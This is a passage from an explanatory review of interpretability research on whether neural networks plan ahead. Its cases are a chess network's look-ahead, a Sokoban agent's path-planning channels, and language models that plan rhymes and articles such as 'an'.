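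These results meet the definition of look-ahead, since the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. They also go beyond what researchers have found in Othello-GPT. The current board prompts the network to represent moves that have not happened yet, as the rook is still on d4 and the pawn has not captured. However, the experiments reveal only the squares of later moves and some of their consequences, not the complete future board.

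The account is incomplete for the opponent's reply, because patching the reply's target square had little effect when it differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move look worse. Most of the effects were also weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square, so the network may have some mechanism specific to sacrifices.

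### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to lines of five and seven moves. A seven-move line contains four moves by the solver and three by the opponent. Patching the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. The effects were small for the seventh move, and the probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

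The head L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move and, weakly, from the seventh. The effect is strongest when a piece moves to a square, the opponent's next move goes to the same square, and the solver then plays elsewhere. This holds for both moves one to three and moves three to five, which is hard to explain if the network has only memorised particular three-move tricks. It seems to have learned a mechanism that it can apply at several points in a line. But Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

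Whether pattern matching counts as look-ahead depends on what the matching involves. A network that rated a knight on g6 as promising without representing the rook's later mate would not be looking ahead. But if the pattern includes the later move, and changing the information about that move changes the network's choice, the process meets the definition of look-ahead.

To test whether the network also compares different lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions with two strong candidate moves. The network had to give each candidate a probability of at least 30% and predict the continuation after either with fairly high confidence. Only about 600 puzzles qualified. When Cruz patched the square of one line's third move, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

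Part of this effect arises because the probabilities of all the legal moves add up to 1, so anything that makes one candidate less likely makes the others more likely. The experiment suggests that the network looks ahead along both lines and that the later moves affect which line it ranks higher. But the network may compare the two lines only at the output, where raising one move's score lowers the other's probability.

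The newer network seems to work in a similar way. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the two leading moves in a position. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. Features that supported one move also affected each other much more than they affected features that supported the other move. The network apparently assesses candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction between the assessments.

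Search means look-ahead that compares several lines, so this is modest evidence of search, at least in positions with two good candidate moves. The process is much simpler than the search in Leela's full program, which repeatedly returns to promising moves and revises its estimates as it goes deeper. There is also no evidence that the network compares several possible replies by the opponent, which chess players consider an essential part of calculation.

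Without any external search, the newer network solved 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. These results do not show how far ahead the network looks. A mate in five takes nine turns, but the network can sometimes find the right first move without representing all nine, because attacking the king often looks good for simpler reasons.

### Solutions that the network overrides

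Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the older network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off all later layers' contributions and passed the activations through the usual output stage. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the top-ranked move was a capture in most early layers, a losing queen check in layers 9 and 10, and a rook move in layer 12.

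In other puzzles, the right move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using much the same filters as Jenner's team, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

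An earlier layer could have found the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The link in L12H12 also still mattered. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer, cutting the link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the head's other links.

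The network therefore looked ahead in many of these puzzles, and sometimes needed to in order to find the earlier solution. The 29.9% is a lower bound because the information can take other routes, but heuristics may still have produced some of the earlier solutions.

Sandmann and colleagues traced the network's switch away from the right move to a bias towards safe play. They scored the moves that each layer favoured using measures from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, such as king safety and the number of threats each side has. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. In 63% of the puzzles where the network dropped the right move, that move still ranked first just before the final processing step.

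To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers used ordinary positions rather than puzzles to find the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction in the second-to-last layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

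This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% overstates how many solutions the network had found and then suppressed. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so a bolder player will solve more of them anyway. In the general set, the push also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right before. The late layers also help, since stopping one layer early gives the right move in only 77% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

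The newer network shows a similar weakness even when no long calculation is needed. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred another capture. When Lin and colleagues suppressed the feature that registers White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence.

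Having a plan and acting on it therefore need separate evidence. In a forgotten puzzle, the later moves raise the probability of the right first move, but not enough for the network to choose it. A researcher who looked only at the look-ahead mechanism would predict the wrong move, while one who saw only the move might conclude that the network had not looked ahead. Similarly, jays that spread their nuts evenly in a test of planning may have no plan, or may have one that a stronger habit overrode.

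The network can also represent a winning line and still evaluate the position incorrectly. A second output estimates the result of the game. In the forgotten puzzles, the activations contained information about the winning moves, but this output gave the solver an average winning chance of only 21.6% before the right move, compared with 75.6% after it.

### A network trained to imitate a search

Leela's developers trained this network to reproduce the results of searches that an earlier Leela network had guided. One could therefore object that its look-ahead is just a compressed copy of the search built into another program.

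At each step, the search decides which move to explore further by giving every candidate a score. Sandmann and colleagues describe a rule that amounts to

score = average value found so far + c × policy probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where c sets how much the search explores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move has a policy probability of 0.8, a value of 0.1 and 90 visits, so its score is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 10/91, or about 0.23. A sacrifice has a probability of only 0.05, but its value is 0.6 after 10 visits. Its score is 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10/11, or about 0.67, so the search turns to the sacrifice. If the sacrifice ends up with 600 of 800 visits, the training target for it is 75%.

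The training target thus contains the proportion of visits to each first move, but none of the lines that the search explored. The network could have learned to match these proportions just by storing the answers as habits. The patching experiments show that it does more, because it represents later moves while choosing a move and its choice depends on them. These experiments test how the trained network works, so their result does not depend on what it learned from.

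The forgotten puzzles also show that the network does not exactly reproduce the search it was trained to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles and found that it gave the right move 93.1% of the visits on average. By the standard of its own training, then, the network's preference for safe moves in these positions is a mistake, probably carried over from ordinary games, where safe moves are usually right. In normal use, the external search corrects most of these mistakes. The full program found the right move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles with a limit of 8 positions to examine, and in 99% with a limit of 2,048.

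Leela's training on search results affects how far the finding generalises. Search finds moves that look bad at first but turn out well later, so training on its results strongly favours learning to look ahead. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. Leela is therefore good evidence that a network can look ahead in a single pass, but weak evidence that networks tend to develop this ability without a search to imitate. A network trained only on the rewards from its own moves would be a better test of that tendency.

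## Building and revising plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have run this kind of test on a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network learned from the rewards for its own moves, without a search to imitate. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. A box cannot be pulled, and it cannot be pushed if a wall or another box is on its far side. The player solves a level by getting every box onto a target.

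Because there is no pulling, a single push can make a level unsolvable. In the small level below, everything outside the grid is wall.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | | | |
| 2 | | box | | |
| 3 | wall | | wall | |
| 4 | wall | wall | | target |

The agent can solve this level in seven moves. It steps down to A2, pushes the box right twice to D2, walks through C1 to D1, and pushes the box down twice. But if it goes to B1 and pushes the box down, the box lands in B3 with walls on three sides. The box could then only move up, and to push it up the agent would have to stand at B4, which is a wall. The level can then no longer be solved, although the agent can keep moving until time runs out.

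Full levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 board. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward, but it may block the corridor to another box, which causes problems only many moves later.

### Trained by reward alone

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels. The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training made moves more likely when they led to more reward than the network had predicted, and less likely when they led to less.

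The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Before each move, the network runs its three layers in order three times. Each update combines the numbers at a square with those at neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The memory then carries over to the next move.

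Researchers call this network model-free because its designers gave it no transition model or other explicit world model. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the project page for the study by Bush and colleagues, applies the term "explicit world model" to anything that designers introduce to approximate how an environment works, including an architecture shaped like a planning algorithm. The label "model-free" leaves open what the network learned.

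The network's behaviour suggested that it had learned to plan. It solved 99% of new levels of the basic difficulty, compared with 84% for a rival design with a built-in simulation of future moves. It also coped with up to seven boxes after training on four, and its performance fell by only 3.5%. Most suggestively, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. A similar network whose memory was not laid out like the board showed no such gain.

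In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level, even though it loses points for every step. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the course it had taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The walking itself evidently matters little,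 and training seems to have favoured it because it gives the network more rounds of computation before an irreversible push.

A benefit from extra computation does not by itself show that the network plans. Information spreads through the network from square to square, so it might just need time to register what is on the far side of the board. A rat's pause at a junction is ambiguous in the same way, but with the network, researchers could examine what the extra rounds compute.

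### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also output "never". Because these predictions concern the agent's future moves, researchers can't check them until the level is over.

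A probe could be right on most squares by always answering "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1 (maximum 1), which is high only if a probe detects most of the real pushes in a given direction and gives few false alarms. For the four directions of box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Comparison probes given only the contents of that square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. For the agent's own steps, probes on the third layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84, and the comparison probes scored between 0 and 0.23.

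These comparison probes received very little input. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised their scores for box pushes to about 0.4. Adding the same squares improved the probes on the second layer by only a point or two, which suggests that the network stores the planned push at the square where the push will happen.

The plan is therefore more like a map covered in arrows than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also tested for a list by training much larger probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only modestly better than probes given only the board. The arrows do not show when each push will happen, but they can mark pushes far in the future. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

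### Plans that form and change

Reading the arrows after each round of computation shows how a plan develops. In one hand-made level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have reached the far side or another box. Over the next few rounds, the network replaced these arrows with ones for a longer route. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and after three rounds the arrows led the other box elsewhere.

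The plan also responded to changes that never happen in ordinary play. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the arrows went around it. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the arrows followed the shortcut in some levels and stayed on the old route in others. Arrows even formed in levels without an agent to move the boxes, though in some of these the plan later vanished.

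Bush and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often the network drops a bad plan. A further experiment gives firmer evidence. Each level had a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target would permanently block the corridor. If the network works its way back from the far end, longer corridors should require more computation, and they did. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10 and three when it was 14.

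The probes showed why. At first, the arrows led the agent straight into the nearest box, which would have blocked the corridor. During the extra steps, a path grew backwards from the far end to the mouth of the corridor. The arrows then changed so that the agent would push the first box out of the way.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box. Without edits, the agent took the shorter option. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its direction for the first step or push to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the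 edits with random numbers.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random numbers | Box goes the long way | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from one set of random numbers to another. Any disturbance along the short route may divert the agent from it. Edits using the probes' directions still did far better in most cases, and the arrows decoded after an edit usually formed a new path along the long route.

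Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent always blocked the corridor unless it had extra time. Adding an arrow that led the agent into the corridor, or one that moved the first box aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. These edits had much the same effect as letting the network compute for longer.

These were simple levels made for the purpose. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues tried single edits at 24,000 points in some of the hardest standard levels. An edit sent a box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck against a wall, and once the edits stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan. That would be expected of a system that evaluates its plans. But an edit to one square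 also leaves the old plan intact on all the others, and Taufeeque and colleagues think this contradiction may explain some of the failures.

Bush and colleagues also tracked when the arrows appeared during training. They saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million of 250 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the arrows and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five extra steps of computation. The two measures rose together, and the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its arrows were well formed. Because many abilities improve together early in training, this correlation is weak evidence by itself. Together with the results from the corridor levels and the edits, it supports the view that extra time helps because the network uses it to improve the plan.

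### How the network draws a path

Probes can find a plan without revealing how the network produced it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of that process from the network's weights. The researchers found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of the plan, and they call these path channels. In a channel for "box right", for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Twenty of the path channels are for box pushes, 10 are for the agent's steps and 29 combine several directions.

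Each direction has more than one channel, partly because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Short-term channels mainly hold pushes due within about ten moves, and long-term channels hold pushes due later. The network keeps the second box's push in a long-term channel until the first box's push has happened, then moves it to a short-term one.

The network turns the picture of a level into a path through four processes. First, it gives some activity to the squares next to boxes and targets. It then extends this activity forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets using learned kernels, which are small grids of weights that link each square to its neighbours. It gives walls negative values, which spread back along any path that runs into a wall. Finally, where two planned pushes start from the same square, the stronger suppresses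 the weaker.

The small level at the start of the section is enough to follow all four. In a much simplified version, with invented numbers, each possible push has one value, and every round updates it by the rule

new value = starting signal + 0.5 × (value of the push before it on the path + value of the push after it)

The starting signal is 0.4 for pushes next to the box or the target and 0 for all other pushes. A push that would begin on a wall square always has the value −1.

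| Push | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from B2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Right from C2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Down from D2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Down from D3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Down from B2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Down from B3 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Right from C4 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At the start, the box at B2 could go right or down, and both pushes have the same value. A box could enter the target at D4 from above or from the left, so "down from D3" and "right from C4" are active too.

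In round 1, activity spreads forwards from B2 to C2 and backwards from D3 to D2. The two halves now meet, because a box pushed right from C2 arrives at D2. A second path starts down from B2, but the wall at B4 makes the value at B3 negative: 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.3. The wall at B4 also cancels "right from C4", since no box could come from there.

In round 2, every push on the good path gains value from its neighbours. The negative value at B3 spreads to B2 and lowers "down from B2" by 0.15, from 0.4 to 0.25. Two pushes still compete at B2, so the rule needs a last step that subtracts each push's value from the other's. That leaves 0.25 for right and −0.25 for down, so only the push to the right remains. The agent avoids the fatal push, although nothing in the calculation represents the box staying in B3 for the rest of the game.

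The real network runs these processes together. Its kernels for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Other channels copy the planned pushes into a route for the agent and select its next move.

### Testing the mechanism

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their contents should harm the agent's play. Taufeeque and colleagues set these channels' values from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. On medium levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair because there are more path channels, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

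This result is also relevant to stimulus-independence. The network evidently relies on what it stored earlier, since it plays much worse when it loses that information. It does so even though the whole board stays in view throughout a level, which would in principle let it work everything out again before each move. However, the board still prompts the plan in the first place.

The researchers then edited the channels at 10,000 points in standard levels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and editing the agent channels in 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. The agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, which lowers their success rate. Edits to the channels that hold only the next move succeeded about 99% of the time, but those channels feed the output almost directly, so this result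 is weak evidence of planning.

A separate experiment tested what negative values at walls do. On a 20 by 20 level, the path growing backwards from the target ran into a dead end. Negative activity spread back from the wall, and the path then took a different turn and reached the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network extended the path through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned push next to a negative square had suddenly lost more than half its value. Making the square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

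Training produces this mechanism reliably. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks, each trained from a different random starting point. They identified the channels in these networks with an automatic method, which had agreed only moderately well with their own labels for the first network. The replication therefore supports the general design more strongly than the exact number of channels.

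The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair a failure. On a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end, the network failed because activity faded after 10 to 15 squares, before the two halves of the path could meet. Its training boards had never required longer paths. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve the level without further training. (One passage of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the detailed account, the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The researchers also had to replace the network's output stage, which accepts only boards of the original size, with a small probe that reads off the next move.

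### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

By Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, the agent forms plans, since the arrows make connected routes from boxes to targets long before the agent follows them. The edits show that these plans influence its actions.

It is harder to judge whether the network evaluates its plans, because any evaluation is so local. A planner that scored complete futures would follow each route in the small level to its end. In Taufeeque's version of the game, pushing right earns 1 point for the box and 10 for the level, minus 0.1 for each of seven moves, for a total of 10.3. Pushing down loses 0.1 points a move until the 120-move time limit, for a total loss of 12. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values for whole plans and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with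 the highest predicted value.

The later study suggests that the network instead has something like the scores of the model-free chooser in the four-room maze, because each number in the path channels indicates how good it would be to make a certain push from a certain square. Unlike those scores, the numbers don't reflect a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because a shorter path takes fewer rounds to complete. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by starting the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and one 7. The network chose the longer path when each needed two more squares to reach the target, but it chose the shorter path when the longer one needed three more and the shorter one needed two.

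The network can therefore select a worse plan because it finished that plan first, or because activity along it happened to be stronger. It still predicts consequences, since its extension kernels encode where a box will be after each push and so form part of a transition model. A path that leads into a wall also loses strength before the agent moves. This meets the definition of planning used by Bush and colleagues, which does not require a total score.

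Whether this process counts as search also depends on the definition. The network extends several paths at once, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones. It therefore compares paths more directly than the chess network, where rival moves may compete only at the output. It does not search in the stricter sense of the 2024 study, which requires choosing among plans by their predicted value.

Taufeeque and colleagues explain how a wall cancels a path, but only partly explain how the network drops a route because the agent could never get behind the box. They also cannot explain how the network chooses which box to move next, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes the plan.

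### A method made for grids

The algorithm works largely because the game suits the network. A push has the same effect everywhere on a Sokoban board, so one kernel can extend a path from any square. Each push moves a box only one square, which is about as far as a kernel can carry information in one update. The boxes and targets are also obvious places to start planning forward and backward, whereas in many tasks nobody could list the possible end states to work back from.

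These features make the method efficient because the network can extend paths from several boxes and targets in the same round, whereas conventional search programs usually examine one position at a time. Because the network benefits from these features, its success is weak evidence that other networks would learn to plan this way. Guez and colleagues' flat-memory network learned from the same rewards, but it solved only 74% of levels and did no better with extra time.

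Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. It seems to refine its plan from one layer to the next, much as the chess network looks ahead in a single pass. They also report preliminary results from a simplified version of Pac-Man. But both games use a grid, and the 24-block network also keeps a separate set of activations for each square. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without a grid.

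## Planned words in language models

Planning is harder to detect in text than in Sokoban, partly because text has no squares on which to look for future moves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. A good rhyme at the end of a line of verse doesn't show that the model planned it, because the model could have chosen each word to suit the words before it and selected the rhyming word only at the end.

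A probe can predict a model's later words even when the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave several models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Before the model wrote any of it, a probe could often tell which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in one model. They then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one. The wording before the animal's name showed no sign of preparing for it either. One model introduced a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals.

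### Two conditions for a hidden plan

Hanna and Ameisen define hidden planning by two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned word, so that it fits.

A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the next word is "is" regardless of the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't help produce "is", and there is no backward planning.

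Backward planning resembles working out the steps to a goal, but a model could meet both conditions without comparing options or predicting where each would lead. The conditions therefore do not include the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require of a planner.

### From "accountant" to "an"

In Hanna and Ameisen's main example, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "a" or "an", depending on the profession that follows. To find out what determines the model's output, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activity as a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each stands for one concept. In the largest model they analysed this way, features for "accountant" were active before the article was produced. These activated features that promote "an", which the model then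 produced.

The five models were Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was right, but the two smallest also wrote it where "an" was right. The three larger models got "an" right more often as their size increased, and only the largest exceeded 80%.

In a second task, models had to say how many animals remain when, for example, four of five dogs leave. This required writing "is" before "1" and "are" before larger numbers. When the correct verb was "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion model did slightly worse than chance, and the two largest made no mistakes. The small models could do the arithmetic, since they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", but they did not use the number in time to choose the verb. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", even the largest model got "la" right at most 60% of the time, and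 the researchers found few features for the planned word.

To test whether the features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in examples that a model had got right, and multiplied them by five in examples it had got wrong. Zeroing them made the models worse at writing "an", and boosting them made the models, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, much better at it. Neither change had much effect on "a". That makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the planned word only to write "an" instead. Boosting randomly chosen active features did not help.

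A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, just because their output resembles the pattern for that word. To test this, the researchers repeated the changes while holding all the model's other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. Zeroing the "accountant" features now did less damage, and boosting them did harm as often as good. Most of their influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

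Hanna and Ameisen found similar effects for "an accountant" and "is 1". The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and plan nothing, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1". Their evidence for simple planning is good, but the model plans only one word beyond the next.

### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic had already reported a longer plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked it to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

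Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in the model at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with the rhyme and the meaning combining at the last moment to produce "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosting one for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.

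The planned word also influenced the words that came before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line that ended in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but does not rhyme.

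This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions over a whole line of verse. The two candidates also hint that the model chooses between plans, though the experiments do not show that it worked out how each line would go before preferring one. The experiments also do not show how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

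Hanna and Ameisen looked for planned rhymes in Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model they tested produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning.

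They found little backward planning. To test for it, they took the second lines that the models had written with and without the change, removed the last word of each, and steered the models towards the new rhyme as they finished the lines. If the models had built their lines to suit that rhyme, they should have reached it more easily from the lines written with the change, but there was no clear difference. The models usually began the second line with little preparation and, near its end, used the end of the first line to recover the sound they needed. A chickadee that remembers a cache only when it reaches it would be doing something similar.

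The two studies are not perfectly comparable because Lindsey and colleagues injected particular words, while the Qwen-3 experiment injected sounds. Many words share a sound, so ending a line with one of them takes less preparation than ending it with "rabbit". When Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards particular words in prose, the larger models sometimes prepared for them with phrases such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it.

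The way models are trained may explain why such planning is rare. In ordinary training, the model predicts each word of an existing text and then receives the correct word, whatever it predicted. If it fails to predict "an", it still receives "an", and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model would be under more pressure to plan if it had to continue from its own earlier words, as in reinforcement learning. The Sokoban agent was trained with reinforcement learning, so it did have to continue from its own earlier moves.

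### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other open models also carry the rhyme forward to the line break, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. Using probes, they could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and the probes worked better in larger models in all three families.

The researchers then swapped activations, as in the chess experiments. For example, they replaced the activations from a first line ending in "fright" with those from the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of completions that rhymed with the new word when the researchers swapped activations in every layer.

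| Model | Swap at the rhyme word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the line break. In its early layers, swapping activations at the rhyme word changed the outcome. Around layer 30 that effect dropped sharply, and swaps at the line break changed the outcome instead. Ma and Rui traced the transfer largely to five attention heads, which could produce about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer swap at the line break. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a related method, adding the average difference between two rhymes to a model's activations. According to Ma and Rui, that team also found that most open models of up to about 30 billion weights keep relying on the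 rhyme word.

In every other model, a probe at the line break detects information that the model barely uses there. Size alone does not explain the exception, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is much larger than the Gemma model. The figures are rough, since they rest on five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each. The experiment measured only whether the rhyme changed, so it does not show that the Gemma model builds the rest of its line around the rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

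### Plans that settle as the text grows

A plan may also change while the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model starts with a biased plan and corrects it as its own text accumulates. They express this with Bayes' rule:

probability of a continuation ∝ how well it accounts for the prompt × how common such continuations are

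A prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text the model produces, so the model is less certain what response the prompt requires, and what is common in general has more influence. As the model adds its own words, the text more closely resembles its usual output, and the particular task has more influence.

The researchers tested two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In one task, each model wrote 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. A regression on the model's activations predicted the numbers it would write eight tokens later, and the predictions improved as the list grew. By the end of the list, the regression explained nearly 80% of the variation in one model's numbers and almost all of it in the other's.

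In another task, the models saw 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, the first number from the 8-billion-parameter model averaged −1.9, and later numbers moved towards the true average. When the researchers started again with only the model's own numbers as examples, its first number averaged 9.4. With a true average of −30, however, its first number was further from the true average the second time, and the other model improved only slightly at best.

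These results fit the proposal, but they are weak evidence of planning because Yan and colleagues did not alter the activations. The models always wrote their most probable next token, which may have made their lists repetitive and therefore predictable without a plan. A model would also correct its early bias if it only became better at estimating the next number as the list grew. By contrast, researchers could watch the Sokoban agent's plan change before it moved, and could edit that plan.

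### Plans written out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may list the steps of a solution, identify one that fails and try another. If the final answer depends on that text, the process can meet all three requirements for planning, and anyone can read the plan.

Such planning is offline in that it happens before the model acts. A model reasoning about a chess move, for example, can discard the move before playing it. The planning is not offline with respect to the text, because each word of the plan is an output that then becomes input for the next word. The model can therefore store its plan in the text, so a good written plan is little evidence of a stimulus-independent representation inside the model.

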